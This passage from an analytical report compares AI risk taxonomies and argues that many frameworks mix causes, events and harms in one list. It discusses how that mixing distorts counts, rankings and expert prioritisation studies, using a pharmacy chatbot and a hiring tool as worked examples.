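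NIST's profile for generative AI similarly mixes different kinds of entries. The AI Alliance, a coalition of companies and universities, reproduces the list of risks from the April 2024 draft, and the final version that July kept most of the names. "Confabulation", a model's invention of false statements, is an event. "Human-AI configuration", the way people and a system work together, is a source. The draft's "environmental" entry concerns a harm, while "information security" is the name of a profession. The pharmacy's case involves both a confabulation and a configuration in which no pharmacist checked the answer, so an analyst could record it under both entries here as well.

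*A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) lists causes separately from risks, with 13 categories of systemic risk and 50 sources drawn from 86 academic papers. It defines a source as the "causal or contributing factor to the harm in focus". For example, energy-intensive computing is a source, and the effect on the environment is a risk. The paper adopts the AI Act's definition of systemic risk, which does not use the word "threat", but it also describes systemic risks as "large-scale threats".

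The list of risk categories and the list of sources still contain some of the same kinds of things. The categories include a harm, "discrimination", and an event, "control", which covers AI systems acting against human interests. The difficulty of regulating AI appears in both lists, as the category "governance" and as the source "rapid development outpacing regulation". The sources also include "autonomy risk" and "risks from network interconnectivity", which are named as risks, and the exploitation of low-paid data workers, which is a harm already happening. Some of this may come from the reviewed papers, since the taxonomy records how academics describe systemic risks without judging whether they are right. It is also a first version, based on a rapid review and intended to be refined.

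*TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023) sorts risks by accountability. Its decision tree starts with harm to society and branches on whether a unified group created the technology, whether its creators expected a major impact, whether they expected a substantial risk, whether they intended harm and whether they were acting for a state. The branches end in six types, from "diffusion of responsibility" to "state weaponization".

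In one of the fictional cases, a social media company generates a large collection of hate speech to train a moderation tool. The collection leaks, and people who want to stir up hatred use its insults. The collection is a source, the leak is an event and the spread of hatred is a harm, but the tree puts all three under one type, an impact bigger than the creators expected. Because the tree classifies whole chains, it is less likely than a mixed list to split one accident into several risks. But the same harm can appear under several types. Unemployment rises in both a story about diffuse responsibility and one about a chatbot that gives bad advice, so a labour ministry looking for unemployment risks would have to search the whole tree.

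Even Critch and Russell put misinformation at two stages of a causal chain. They list it as an example of a harm that indifferent companies allow, but in their introduction they call it a "risk factor" that affects humanity's ability to survive as a healthy civilisation. Both uses make sense, because a harm that ends one chain can start another, but a reader who searched only for the word "misinformation" would not know which was meant.

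### Lists of harms

A list of harms ought to be easier to keep consistent, because every entry should describe a way somebody is left worse off. Abercrombie, Benbouzid and colleagues (2024) tried to write one in *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms* for AIAAIC, an independent initiative that keeps a public record of AI incidents. They distinguish harms from causes and risks, and define a harm as any damage, including physical and psychological damage, that the use of a system does to third parties. Their taxonomy has 69 specific harms and nine types of harm, including physical, financial and environmental.

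Most of the specific harms in the taxonomy are losses, such as loss of life, damage to property or the loss of a job, but some are causes of harm. The taxonomy defines "over-reliance" as an unfettered or obsessive belief in the quality of a system, "resulting in" addiction, anxiety, complacency and other problems. It defines "coercion/manipulation" as the covert use of technology to change people's beliefs and behaviour, and lists the resulting damage separately.

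Calling manipulation a harm is easier to defend than calling over-reliance one. A person whom a machine has secretly steered has already lost some control over her decisions, and the taxonomy counts loss of autonomy as a harm in itself. Over-reliance may do no damage until the system makes a mistake. The pharmacy's customer would have been fine trusting the chatbot if it had given him the right dose.

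The working group tested its definitions between February and April 2024, when members made more than 1,000 annotations of 39 incidents and revised the entries they disagreed on. This kind of test can show whether people apply a label consistently, but annotators could agree perfectly on which incidents involve over-reliance even if over-reliance isn't a harm. Nobody outside the group had tested the taxonomy when the paper appeared.

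Annotators also mark each harm as "actual" if public sources explicitly report that it happened, or "potential" if the sources suggest that it is reasonably likely. Mia Hoffmann and Heather Frase's AI harm framework (2023), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), likewise separates harm that has occurred from harm that could occur, and tangible from intangible harm. CSET's scheme for coding incidents also has a label for near-misses. If a pharmacist had caught the chatbot's mistake in time, the liver damage would have been a potential harm. This works well because the name and stage of "liver damage" stay the same, and a second label records whether it has happened.

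Several other harm lists include things that come before any damage:

- *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) proposes a taxonomy of harms "without including the causal factors that lead to them", but its example of an operational harm is automated decision-making. That may be shorthand for the damage done by bad decisions.
- Khan and Prithula (2026), in *In Quest of an Extensible Multi-Level Harm Taxonomy for Adversarial AI*, list at least 66 harms, one of which is "exposure to cyberattack". Exposure is a vulnerability, and an exposed system may never come under attack. Their "communication system failures" are easier to justify because they count damage to systems as harm.
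- *AgentDoG* (2026), a safety framework for AI agents, has separate classifications for the source of a risk, the way an agent fails and the resulting harm. Its table of harms nevertheless includes actions that increase a system's "vulnerability to attacks or misuse".
- Microsoft's *Types of AI harm* includes output that "could facilitate real-world harm", which makes a possible cause of harm a type of harm.

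Khan and Prithula tested each category by asking whether removing it would leave some kind of wrong that the others could not express, and every category passed. This is a reasonable way to check for redundant categories, but it does not show whether each entry within them is a harm. "Political oppression", for instance, appears in the names of two entries, one about society and one about individuals.

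*Appendix 1 Harm Benefit Category Tables*, from the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a US think tank, lists medical misdiagnosis as an example of harm and includes wrong drug recommendations under it. By this definition, the pharmacy chatbot's answer counts as a harm even if the customer ignores it and reads the packet. The tables also assign the top score where there are clear risks of physical harm, for example because a system has few safeguards. Safeguards mainly affect how likely an injury is, so a score that appears to measure harm partly measures risk.

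### Hazards, vulnerabilities and capabilities

MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs AI benchmarks, uses "hazard" for the twelve categories of its AILuminate safety test, first released in December 2024. They include violent crimes, hate, privacy, suicide and self-harm, and specialised advice on subjects such as health. The benchmark sends prompts to a chatbot and assesses whether the answers would, for example, help or encourage somebody to commit a violent crime. The hazard is therefore the answer, a potential source of harm in Guide 51's sense, although the violent crimes category is named after what the answer might lead to. The chatbot's advice on paracetamol would come under specialised advice, whether or not anyone followed it.

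Security specialists usually start with weaknesses. OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security, publishes a top ten for applications built on language models, and the 2025 edition calls its entries both risks and vulnerabilities. "Vector and embedding weaknesses", which concern how an application stores and retrieves documents for a model, are clearly vulnerabilities. "System prompt leakage", in which a model reveals its hidden instructions, is an event. Prompt injection, first on the list, is strictly an attack, and the vulnerability is the application's openness to it.

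OWASP also classes misinformation as a vulnerability, with possible results that include security breaches, reputational damage and legal liability. Abercrombie and colleagues list nearly the same thing, which they call "information degradation", as a harm to society. OWASP writes for the people who build and defend an application. For the pharmacy, a chatbot that makes things up is a weakness in its product, and the customer's lawsuit is one of the consequences.

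Developers of the most advanced models often sort their lists by capability, meaning what a model can do. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2025) sets thresholds for three capabilities: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; offensive cyberoperations; and advanced autonomy. All three are sources of harm. A model that could help somebody build a weapon has not yet hurt anyone, and Microsoft wants to act before it does.

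Capability thresholds would not flag the pharmacy's chatbot, even if it poisoned many customers, because the harm comes from a capability it lacks. This is reasonable in a framework for large-scale threats to national security and public safety, but it means that "frontier risk" in Microsoft's document and "risk" in Weidinger and colleagues' paper refer to largely different things.

The table gives one entry for each role where a framework has a clear example. A dash means the framework has no clear example among its main entries. Some entries are shortened, and a few could reasonably go in another column.

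| Framework | Word in title | Organising principle | Source | Vulnerability | Event | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weidinger and colleagues | Risks | Type of problem | Cheaper disinformation | – | Leak of private data | Greater inequality |
| NIST's generative AI profile | Risk | Topic | Human-AI configuration | – | Confabulation | Environmental damage |
| *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* | Systemic risks | Area of society, with a separate list of sources | Energy-intensive processes | Limited robustness to adversarial inputs | Loss of control | Discrimination |
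| Critch and Russell | Risks | Accountability | Diffusion of responsibility | – | Criminal weaponization | – |
| Abercrombie and colleagues | Harms | What suffers damage | Radicalisation | Over-reliance | Identity theft | Loss of life |
| CSET | Harm | Tangible or intangible; occurred or possible | – | – | Near-miss | Financial loss |
| Khan and Prithula | Harm | Who or what suffers | Overuse of power | Exposure to cyberattack | Communication system failures | Bodily injury |
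| MLCommons | Hazards | Subject of the chatbot's answer | Specialised advice | – | Violent crimes | Suicide and self-harm |
| OWASP | None ("Top 10") | Security weakness | Supply chain | Vector and embedding weaknesses | System prompt leakage | – |
| Microsoft | None | Capability | Offensive cyberoperations | – | – | – |

### Where over-reliance belongs

Many of these lists include over-reliance, but they classify it differently. Abercrombie and colleagues classify it as a psychological harm. *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* includes it twice among its sources of risk, once as "automation bias" and once as the choice to rely too heavily on AI in critical sectors such as finance and healthcare. Weidinger and colleagues mention it as a possible result of people treating a chatbot as if it were human. OWASP gave it a separate entry in 2023, then made it part of the misinformation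 entry in the 2025 edition.

A teaching resource called *List of Harms* has separate columns for hazards and harms, so each item must be classed as one or the other. One row lists opaque automated decisions as the hazard and "misguided trust in automation" as the harm. Another lists automation itself as the hazard and the loss of manual skills as the harm, with the example of pilots who have relied on their instruments for so long that they can't judge which way up the aircraft is.

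The pilots have lost a skill, which is a good reason to call their condition a harm. It is also a vulnerability, because it puts them and their passengers in danger if the instruments fail. The pharmacy's customer had lost nothing by trusting the chatbot until it gave him the wrong dose. No single column is right for every case, but a framework could avoid most of the confusion by specifying who loses what. For example, "pilots lose the ability to fly by hand" clearly describes a harm, while "customers do not check the chatbot's answers" clearly describes a vulnerability.

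### Four examples of mislabelling

In their op-ed *Risks vs. Harms*, Pownall and Kanayama (2025) argue that industry and academia regularly misunderstand the words "risk" and "harm". Charlie Pownall founded AIAAIC, and Maki Kanayama, a privacy lawyer, contributes to it. They give four examples. They are clearly right about one and blame the wrong party in another, and the other two are debatable.

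Microsoft's *Foundations of assessing harm* makes a clear mistake when it classifies "inadequate fail-safes" as a harm. An inadequate fail-safe is a weakness, and the harm is the injury it fails to prevent. The same document suggests that designers write sentences in which a feature fails and a particular stakeholder "could experience" a particular harm. "Inadequate fail-safes" doesn't fit such a sentence, because what a customer would experience is the resulting injury, such as liver damage. *List of Harms*, an adaptation of Microsoft's framework, corrects a closely related entry by listing "inadequate testing" as a hazard and "injury" as the harm.

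Microsoft's *New whitepaper outlines the taxonomy of failure modes in AI agents* (2025) also mixes its terms. It presents a list of failure modes, which are ways for a system to go wrong, and then offers mitigations for "each harm category".

The op-ed's second example is that Critch and Russell include "security breaches" as a type of harm, alongside monetary loss and damage to reputation. Their own text does not do this, but they reproduce a diagram from the 2022 initial draft of NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework*, with coloured annotations marking what they consider societal-scale risks. The example almost certainly comes from that diagram.

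NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023), part of the finished framework, includes a later version of the diagram and describes it as showing examples of potential harms. According to Hyperproof's *Navigating the NIST AI*, a guide from a compliance software company, one of these is harm to an organisation "from security breaches or monetary loss". This phrase joins two stages, because a breach is an event that may cause a loss, while monetary loss is itself a loss. The criticism is fair, but it applies more to NIST's wording than to Critch and Russell's.

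Pownall and Kanayama also object that a Google DeepMind paper on the risks of language models uses "risk" and "harm" interchangeably. They do not name the paper in their text, but the description fits Weidinger and colleagues' work. The six headings support the complaint, but the 2022 paper uses the two words inconsistently rather than as exact synonyms throughout. It distinguishes risks that researchers have observed from those they only anticipate, and the title of the team's 2021 report refers to "risks of harm", which keeps the two ideas apart.

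In the last example, Pownall and Kanayama object that the first International AI Safety Report called the AIAAIC taxonomy of harms a taxonomy of hazards. Pownall co-wrote the taxonomy with Abercrombie and colleagues, and they certainly did not intend it to list hazards. The label is wrong for most of the taxonomy, but it is defensible for entries such as identity theft and covert manipulation, because the safety report's definition of a hazard includes events.

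### Harm as a risk that came true

The op-ed's own definitions are also unusual. Pownall and Kanayama define risks as negative impacts "that will occur" and harms as damage or loss that has already occurred. In the standards, a risk may never lead to harm. The op-ed's definition of harm also excludes future harm, although the taxonomy that Pownall helped to write has a label for "potential" harms.

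*The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025), a conference paper from the same year, similarly defines risk as the possibility that harm will occur and harm as "a risk that has caused damage", crediting both definitions to the OECD. Read literally, the definitions are circular, because harm becomes a chance of harm that has caused damage. A chance can't damage anything. In the warehouse example, the robot broke the worker's leg. The 1-in-200 risk did not become the fracture, since her colleagues will face much the same risk the next morning unless somebody fixes the sensor.

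In the looser meaning, people worry about a risk beforehand and call it a harm once it has happened. Rao and colleagues needed a distinction like this because they were comparing predictions with news. They collected about 460,000 model cards, the documents in which developers describe their models, and found that only 64,116 had a section on risks. Most of those sections were copies or had little content. Removing duplicates left a catalogue of 2,863 risks. They compared these with academics' risks from the MIT AI Risk Repository, a large database of framework entries, and with reports from the AI Incident Database.

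In this comparison, whether something counts as a risk or a harm depends largely on where the researchers found it. If the developer of the pharmacy's chatbot had warned in a model card that it might give wrong medical advice, that advice would count as a risk. If a newspaper then reported the wrong dose and the database included the story, the same advice would count as a harm. This would be so even if the customer was not injured, because the database also accepts cases in which a system failed in practice.

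## What have reviews found when they put the frameworks side by side?

Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the University of Queensland maintain the largest comparison of AI risk frameworks, a public database called the MIT AI Risk Repository. In *The AI Risk Repository*, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026) collected 1,725 entries from 74 documents and found that writers on AI use the same word for different problems and different words for the same problem. They responded with two classifications, one for the causes of risks and one for their effects, but the second mixes sources, events and harms in much the same way as the frameworks it organises.

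An entry is a category or subcategory taken from a framework, so "Privacy risks" can be one entry and "Compromising privacy by leaking sensitive information" another. Slattery and colleagues call the 1,725 entries "distinct risks" in their introduction, but many overlap. The 74 documents include three papers from Weidinger's team at DeepMind and both the interim and full versions of the first International AI Safety Report. Two documents supplied no entries. One is a report on testing a credit-risk model, where "risk" means the chance that a borrower will not repay.

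### Jingle and jangle

Psychologists call the problem with names the jingle-jangle fallacy. The jingle half is assuming that two things are the same because they share a name, and the jangle half is assuming that two things differ because their names do. (Kaplan's two theorems make the same point, so the fallacy is itself a case of two names for one thing.)

Slattery and colleagues give the example of "privacy". In one framework, the concern is that a model will leak sensitive information from its training data, while in another it is that a government will watch its citizens. A developer can address the first by testing whether the model repeats patients' records. That test would not help someone under surveillance, because a surveillance system can harm her while working as its owners intended.

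NIST's "confabulation" and Weidinger and colleagues' "disseminating false or misleading information" are an example of jangle, because they are different names for largely the same problem. The repository puts both in one category.

*A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of a meeting on openness in AI, lists seven categories from an earlier version of the repository but doesn't use the repository's exact name for any of them. Its "fairness and bias" is recognisable as the repository's "discrimination and toxicity", but nothing in its list clearly corresponds to the repository's "malicious actors and misuse".

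### Two classifications instead of one

Slattery and colleagues wanted a single common frame of reference but found two types of framework. Some, such as Critch and Russell's accountability tree, described antecedents, meaning how, when or why a risk might arise. Others described outcomes, such as discrimination or misinformation, without exploring their causes. Specific outcomes often did not fit into the causal categories, which were too broad to be useful by themselves. For example, "unintended, after deployment" could apply to a wrong dose of paracetamol or a broken leg.

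The team therefore built two classifications, so that each entry could be sorted into both. For each one, they took an existing framework, tried to sort a sample of entries with it, changed the categories to accommodate entries that did not fit, and tried again.

The Causal Taxonomy started from a 2016 paper by Roman Yampolskiy on how AI might become dangerous. His scheme used timing and cause, but the coders found "cause" too broad, because intent and timing seemed to be part of it. They replaced it with "actor", and then with "entity" after an expert objected that a tool can be involved in a killing without being an actor. The final version asks three questions about each entry:

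- **Entity:** did a human or an AI system cause the risk?
- **Intent:** was it an expected or an unexpected result of pursuing a goal?
- **Timing:** did it occur before or after deployment?

Each question also has an "other" option for mixed or unclear cases.

The Domain Taxonomy, which started from Weidinger and colleagues' 2022 list, has seven domains and 24 subdomains. The pharmacy chatbot's wrong answer would go under "false or misleading information" in this taxonomy, and under "AI", "unintentional" and "post-deployment" in the other taxonomy.

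Together, the two taxonomies separate the two meanings of privacy quite well. Leaks have their own subdomain, while surveillance shares one with disinformation. The coders attributed 60% of the entries on leaks to AI systems and classed 55% as unintentional. In the subdomain that includes surveillance, they attributed 72% of the entries to humans and classed 89% as intentional.

The overall figures are harder to interpret. The frameworks attribute risks to AI systems (42%) about as often as to humans (38%), but 62% of entries concern the period after deployment and only 13% the period before. Slattery and colleagues suggest that focusing too much on deployed systems may lead people to overlook threats from development. However, some of the gap may come from the stage at which frameworks name a problem rather than from neglect of development, because the coders recorded timing as each framework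 presented it. Bias in the same hiring tool would be coded as pre-deployment if a framework listed "skewed training data" and as post-deployment if it listed "women lose interviews".

### The entries that would not fit

The team coded 1,480 entries (86%) with the Causal Taxonomy. Another 136 gave too little information about entity, intent or timing, and the team discarded 87, mainly for not meeting its definition of risk. The supplement does not account for the remaining 22 of the 1,725 entries. The team coded slightly more entries, 1,506, with the Domain Taxonomy.

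The team used the Society for Risk Analysis's definition of risk, "the possibility of an unfortunate occurrence", and limited it to occurrences associated with developing or deploying AI. The definition does not mention severity, and an "occurrence" could be a leak, an attack or an injury. This breadth is useful for collecting entries from many kinds of framework, but coders cannot use the definition to tell one stage from another.

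Discarding the entry "Governance - Regulation" seems fair, since the framework it came from did not explain how regulation was a risk. The coders also found "damage to political and economic institutions" too broad to code. It is one of the clearer descriptions of a harm, but it does not name a cause, which the Causal Taxonomy requires.

Coding also depended on individual judgement, since a single reviewer coded each entry and discussed it with the team where relevant. When an entry fitted several subdomains, the reviewer had to choose the most relevant. AI-generated disinformation, for example, could go under misinformation or malicious use. When the team chose documents, two people screened titles and abstracts independently and agreed on 21 of 23 in a trial, but the team reports no agreement figure for the coding. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that coding everything twice would have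 reduced the risk of bias and error, and that they have not tested whether people outside the team can use the taxonomies reliably.

Another review shows why such a test would be worthwhile. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) had a language model rate papers on AI ethics and AI safety by how far each engaged with the other field and integrated the two fields' ideas. They then rated 272 of the papers themselves. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration. It rose to 0.68 and 0.62 after they read the model's reasons and changed some of their own ratings. Their task was different and their sample was full of unusual cases, so the repository's coders may have agreed much more closely, but nobody has measured how closely they did.

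### What the search could find

The team's database search required "risk", "harm" or "hazard" in the title, abstract or keywords, so it would have missed a security paper that used only "threat" or "vulnerability".

The omission probably matters less than it seems, because the search supplied only 21 of the 74 documents. Another 13 came from following citations and 40 from experts, who could have suggested security frameworks. Even so, OWASP's top ten is not among the 74. *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* (Golpayegani, Pandit and colleagues, 2026) includes two security taxonomies in its overview that are also missing, one from the AI Vulnerability Database and one from NIST on attacks against machine learning. Some of these might have failed the team's other criteria, which excluded frameworks about a single category of risk.

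After registering its research plan in April 2024, the team added that exclusion and another, which removed documents that focused on sources of risk or on how to assess risk. A further rule removed documents that discussed impacts or outcomes without specifying risks. These rules excluded some documents about the causes of risk and some about its effects, so the repository may make mixed lists look more typical than they are.

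The team did not exclude every list of sources. *Sources of Risk of AI Systems*, a 2022 paper by Steimers and Schneider, is in the database and was one of four key papers that the team used to check whether its screening worked. It may have been included because the full rule excludes only sources discussed "at a high level of abstraction". Adding criteria late is not improper, and Slattery and colleagues disclose it, but the added criteria mean that readers can't use the repository to count how many frameworks list only sources or only harms.

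### Effects, or hazards and harms?

Slattery and colleagues describe the Domain Taxonomy as classifying risks by their "effects" in their summary, as capturing "consequent harms" in their introduction, and as cataloguing "hazards and harms" in their results. In Guide 51's terms, only the last description allows for anything that comes before the harm. Other researchers have adopted the narrower reading. Golpayegani and colleagues say that the taxonomy focuses on consequences and impacts, and *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) groups it with taxonomies that classify incidents by the harm they caused.

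The definitions of the 24 subdomains do not support that reading. The table sorts them by stage, according to what each definition mainly describes, and counts vulnerabilities and hazardous properties of a system as sources. This sorting is this report's interpretation, not a result from the paper. The last column adds up the rounded percentages of coded entries in each subdomain.

| Stage | Subdomains (names shortened) | Number | Share of entries |
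|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Unequal performance across groups; security vulnerabilities and attacks; over-reliance; competitive dynamics; governance failure; dangerous capabilities; lack of capability or robustness; lack of transparency; multi-agent risks | 9 | 36% |
| Event | Exposure to toxic content; compromise of privacy; false or misleading information; disinformation and surveillance; cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm; fraud and manipulation; AI pursuing its own goals | 7 | 39% |
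| Harm | Unfair discrimination; loss of consensus reality; loss of human agency; power centralisation; inequality and worse jobs; devaluation of human effort; environmental harm | 7 | 24% |
| No clear stage | AI welfare and rights | 1 | Under 1% |

Only seven of the 24 subdomains are harms, and they hold about a quarter of the entries. Several placements are debatable, since someone who reads abuse written by a chatbot, or whose records have leaked, may already be worse off. Even if toxic content, privacy, unequal performance, over-reliance and AI welfare all moved to the harm row, it would have only 12 of the 24 subdomains. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* also notes that the taxonomy mixes causes and effects.

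No subdomain covers ordinary physical injury. The nearest category is "mass harm", which shares a subdomain with cyberattacks and weapons. The pharmacy customer's liver damage would have to go under false information, over-reliance or lack of robustness, all of which preceded the injury. The definition of false information mentions physical harm only as a possible consequence.

The team did separate two stages in one case. An early version of "AI pursuing its own goals" covered both what a system does and what it can do, and after feedback from the paper's co-authors, the team moved dangerous capabilities into their own subdomain. They could have made the same distinction in "security vulnerabilities and attacks", which still combines a weakness with its exploitation.

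The mixture also affects what the repository can show about gaps. The median framework covers eight of the 24 subdomains, and none covers more than 20. Slattery and colleagues conclude that existing frameworks are generally partial. That is probably true, but a framework that listed every harm and nothing else would match only the seven harm subdomains in the table, so it would look less complete than the median framework.

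The rarest subdomains are not all equally clear gaps. AI welfare appears in only two documents, and since it has been in the taxonomy from an early stage, its rarity is probably real. Multi-agent risks, which arise when AI systems interact with one another, appear in five. But this subdomain was apparently added late, since the supplement's account of how the taxonomy developed ends with 23 subdomains that do not include it, and all five documents are among the last 14 that the team added. Slattery and colleagues do not say whether they recoded the earlier documents after creating the subdomain. If they did not, some of those documents may discuss multi-agent risks without being counted.

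### Has anybody counted the definitions?

The closest thing to a count is in the repository's supplement, which reports that only 12 of the 74 documents explicitly define risk. It quotes all 12 definitions, which fall into four groups:

| What risk means | Documents | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Probability or likelihood combined with severity or consequences | 7 | NIST's generative AI profile; MLCommons |
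| Effect of uncertainty on objectives | 2 | Steimers and Schneider |
| Hazard × exposure × vulnerability | 1 | Hendrycks and Mazeika |
| The bad outcome itself, with or without its causes | 2 | UK government paper on frontier AI |

Seven of the 12 are therefore close to the product-safety definition, which is more agreement than one might expect given the general confusion. The last group, which defines a risk as a harmful outcome, differs most. Under that definition, "risk" and "harm" mean nearly the same thing, although a sentence such as "this risk is unlikely" still makes sense.

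The count of 12 covers only documents that define "risk". The paper by Abercrombie and colleagues defines harm with some care but is not among them, so more than 12 documents must define at least one of the main terms. The supplement does not give similar figures for harm, hazard, threat or vulnerability, or count how many frameworks put different stages in the same list.

Others have said that such mixing is common without measuring it. Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar (2026), in *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy*, write that most taxonomies confuse risks with their causes and with the mechanisms by which they surface. Their example is catalogues that list "dataset bias" beside "discriminatory outcomes" and "lack of team diversity". These are certainly different kinds of things, and an auditor would have to test for each differently. The paper calls the confusion "pervasive" but doesn't say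 how many taxonomies its authors checked. They work for Eticas, an auditing company whose own taxonomy is an alternative to the ones they criticise.

Their labels also show how difficult a count would be. Just after giving unrepresentative training data as an example of a cause, they call dataset bias, which is nearly the same thing, a mechanism. They also define risks as "abstract harms", which leaves out likelihood, so an entry they would accept as a risk might count as a harm under Guide 51.

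Khan and Prithula similarly say that writers rarely define harm precisely enough for serious analysis, but they give no figures. Irigoyen and colleagues compare the risk categories in different taxonomies and find that taxonomies commonly divide risks into technical and non-technical ones. They do not compare how the taxonomies define their terms.

*Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (2025) does compare definitions, but of "risk management". It covers 13 documents on reducing AI risks. All of them refer to risk management, but only some define it in a structured way, and those definitions differ in scope. For example, some emphasise governance, while others emphasise monitoring a system in use. Two organisations could therefore agree on a list of risks and still mean different things when they promise to manage them.

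Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh counted words on a much larger scale, in 3,555 papers. They found that AI ethics papers focus more on injustice and tangible harms, while AI safety papers focus more on anticipating risks from what AI systems may be able to do. They also found that 75% of the ethics papers and 60% of the safety papers never refer to the other field. This could help explain why the fields' vocabularies differ, but word counts can't show what an author means by a word, such as whether "risk" refers to a probability or an injury.

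To measure how often frameworks mix stages, at least two people would have to independently assign a stage to each entry and report how often they agreed. They could use the repository's 1,725 public entries instead of starting with a new search.

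## What goes wrong when causes, hazards and harms are counted together?

Mixing causes and harms in one list causes few problems until someone counts, ranks or compares the entries. They may then count one causal chain several times, treat the number of entries on a topic as a measure of its importance, rank causes against their own effects, or compare a list of harms with a list of causes and find gaps that aren't there. Two studies from 2026 show how easily these errors can arise. Both used the 24 subdomains of the MIT AI Risk Repository, which mix sources, events and harms. One asked experts to rate the subdomains, and the other compared them with complaints on Reddit.

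### One harm, scored three times

Suppose an employer is considering buying a tool that screens job applications. In this example, which uses invented figures, there is a 0.5 chance that the tool's training data are unrepresentative. If they are, there is a 0.4 chance that the tool will rank some group of applicants unfairly low. If it does, there is a 0.25 chance that qualified people will miss out on jobs they would otherwise have got.

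This calculation assumes that each stage can happen only as a result of the one before, so representative data always give fair rankings and nobody loses a job because of a fair ranking. The probability of the harm is then 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.05. If the employer gives lost jobs a severity of 100, the expected loss is 0.05 × 100 = 5.

But the employer has copied its risk register from a framework that lists all three stages as separate risks. The manager who fills in the register gives each a severity of 100, since each could end in lost jobs.

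| Entry | Probability | Score with severity 100 | Expected loss once it has happened | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrepresentative data | 0.5 | 50 | 10 | 5 |
| Biased rankings | 0.2 | 20 | 25 | 5 |
| Lost jobs | 0.05 | 5 | 100 | 5 |
| Total | | 75 | | 15 |

The manager's total of 75 is fifteen times the real expected loss, for two reasons. First, the manager set the severity of unrepresentative data too high. Such data lead to lost jobs only one time in ten (0.4 × 0.25), so the expected loss once the data are unrepresentative is 10, not 100. When severity is corrected this way, every row comes to 5. Second, the manager added the rows. Each 5 is the same loss measured at a different point in the chain, so even the corrected total of 15 counts the lost jobs three times.

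The order of the manager's scores is also misleading. A cause is at least as likely as any effect that arises only through it, so it never scores lower than that effect when every stage is given the same severity. Here the data score ten times as much as the lost jobs, so the employer might decide to spend its money on better data. That could be a good idea, but the scores are no evidence for it, because perfect data would save 5 and so would a recruiter who caught every biased ranking.

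The last point assumes that bias comes only from the data. Suppose the rankings have a 0.1 probability of being biased even when the data are representative, because the developers chose a poor measure of a good employee. The probability of biased rankings then rises to 0.25 and the true expected loss to 6.25, which is still far below 75. Perfect data would reduce that loss by only 3.75, while catching every biased ranking would eliminate it.

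Adding expected losses is correct when the harms are different. If the original tool might also leak applicants' addresses, with an expected loss of 3, the employer's total is 8, even if one careless engineer caused both problems.

Galdon Clavell and colleagues avoid counting a risk more than once in their audits by giving it a single entry that lists the ways it can surface. Their entry for leaks of sensitive information lists four mechanisms, which they stress "are not separate risks". They still test for two of the four, disclosure and memorisation, separately, with different probes and severity scales.

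### More entries do not mean more danger

The number of entries on a topic depends partly on how finely people have divided it. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* recommends the Repository for identifying "underrepresented risks", such as AI welfare, but a count of entries can't show how many a risk ought to have. Authors who left out AI welfare may have neglected it, or they may have decided that it was unimportant.

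Counting complaints raises a similar problem. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to search 5.7 million Reddit posts from January 2025 to June 2026 for accounts of harm from AI. The model kept about 575,000, although a check of a small sample suggested that about 30% of these were false positives. The model then built a taxonomy of 12 categories and 47 subcategories from the posts rather than from an existing framework.

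User frustration was the largest category, with 45% of posts, followed by hallucinations and other inaccuracies with 16% and psychological distress with 14%. A post could go into several categories, and people who describe another harm are often frustrated too, so this category combines frustration from many different causes. Rowe and colleagues sensibly do not treat its size as a measure of importance. They think many of these posts are routine usability complaints, and probably a lower priority for policymakers than harms specific to AI.

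The Reddit taxonomy has four subcategories for privacy, including leaks of personal information and training on people's data without consent, while the Repository has one subdomain. These counts depend on how finely people divide the topic, so they don't measure how important privacy is.

### Ranking causes against their effects

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked experts to rate the Repository's subdomains, which several of the researchers had helped to create. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and then revise their own. Of the 272 experts, who came from 37 countries, 214 completed all three rounds between September and November 2025. Each expert rated only the subdomains they said they knew about, so the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental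 harm to 163 for lack of transparency.

For each subdomain, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses. The experts gave one set of estimates assuming that governments and organisations would add no new safeguards against AI risks, and another assuming that they would make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts". Without new safeguards, the experts' average estimate of the chance of catastrophic harm was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 subdomains. With those efforts, the estimate stayed above 10% for only five subdomains, but did not fall below 5% for any.

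These were the five highest-ranked subdomains without new safeguards. The stages are those assigned to the subdomains earlier, not the panel's own labels.

| Subdomain | Stage | Mean severity, out of 5 | Chance of catastrophe | Chance with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | Source | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | Source | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | Event | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
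| Power centralisation | Harm | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
| False or misleading information | Event | 3.44 | 12.8% | 5–10% |

The first three entries could all be part of one chain of events. Developers racing each other release a model without enough testing, the model can help design a virus, and somebody uses it to make one. If a million people died, their deaths would count as a catastrophe under all three. A government that divided its budget in proportion to the percentages would pay three times to prevent the same deaths.

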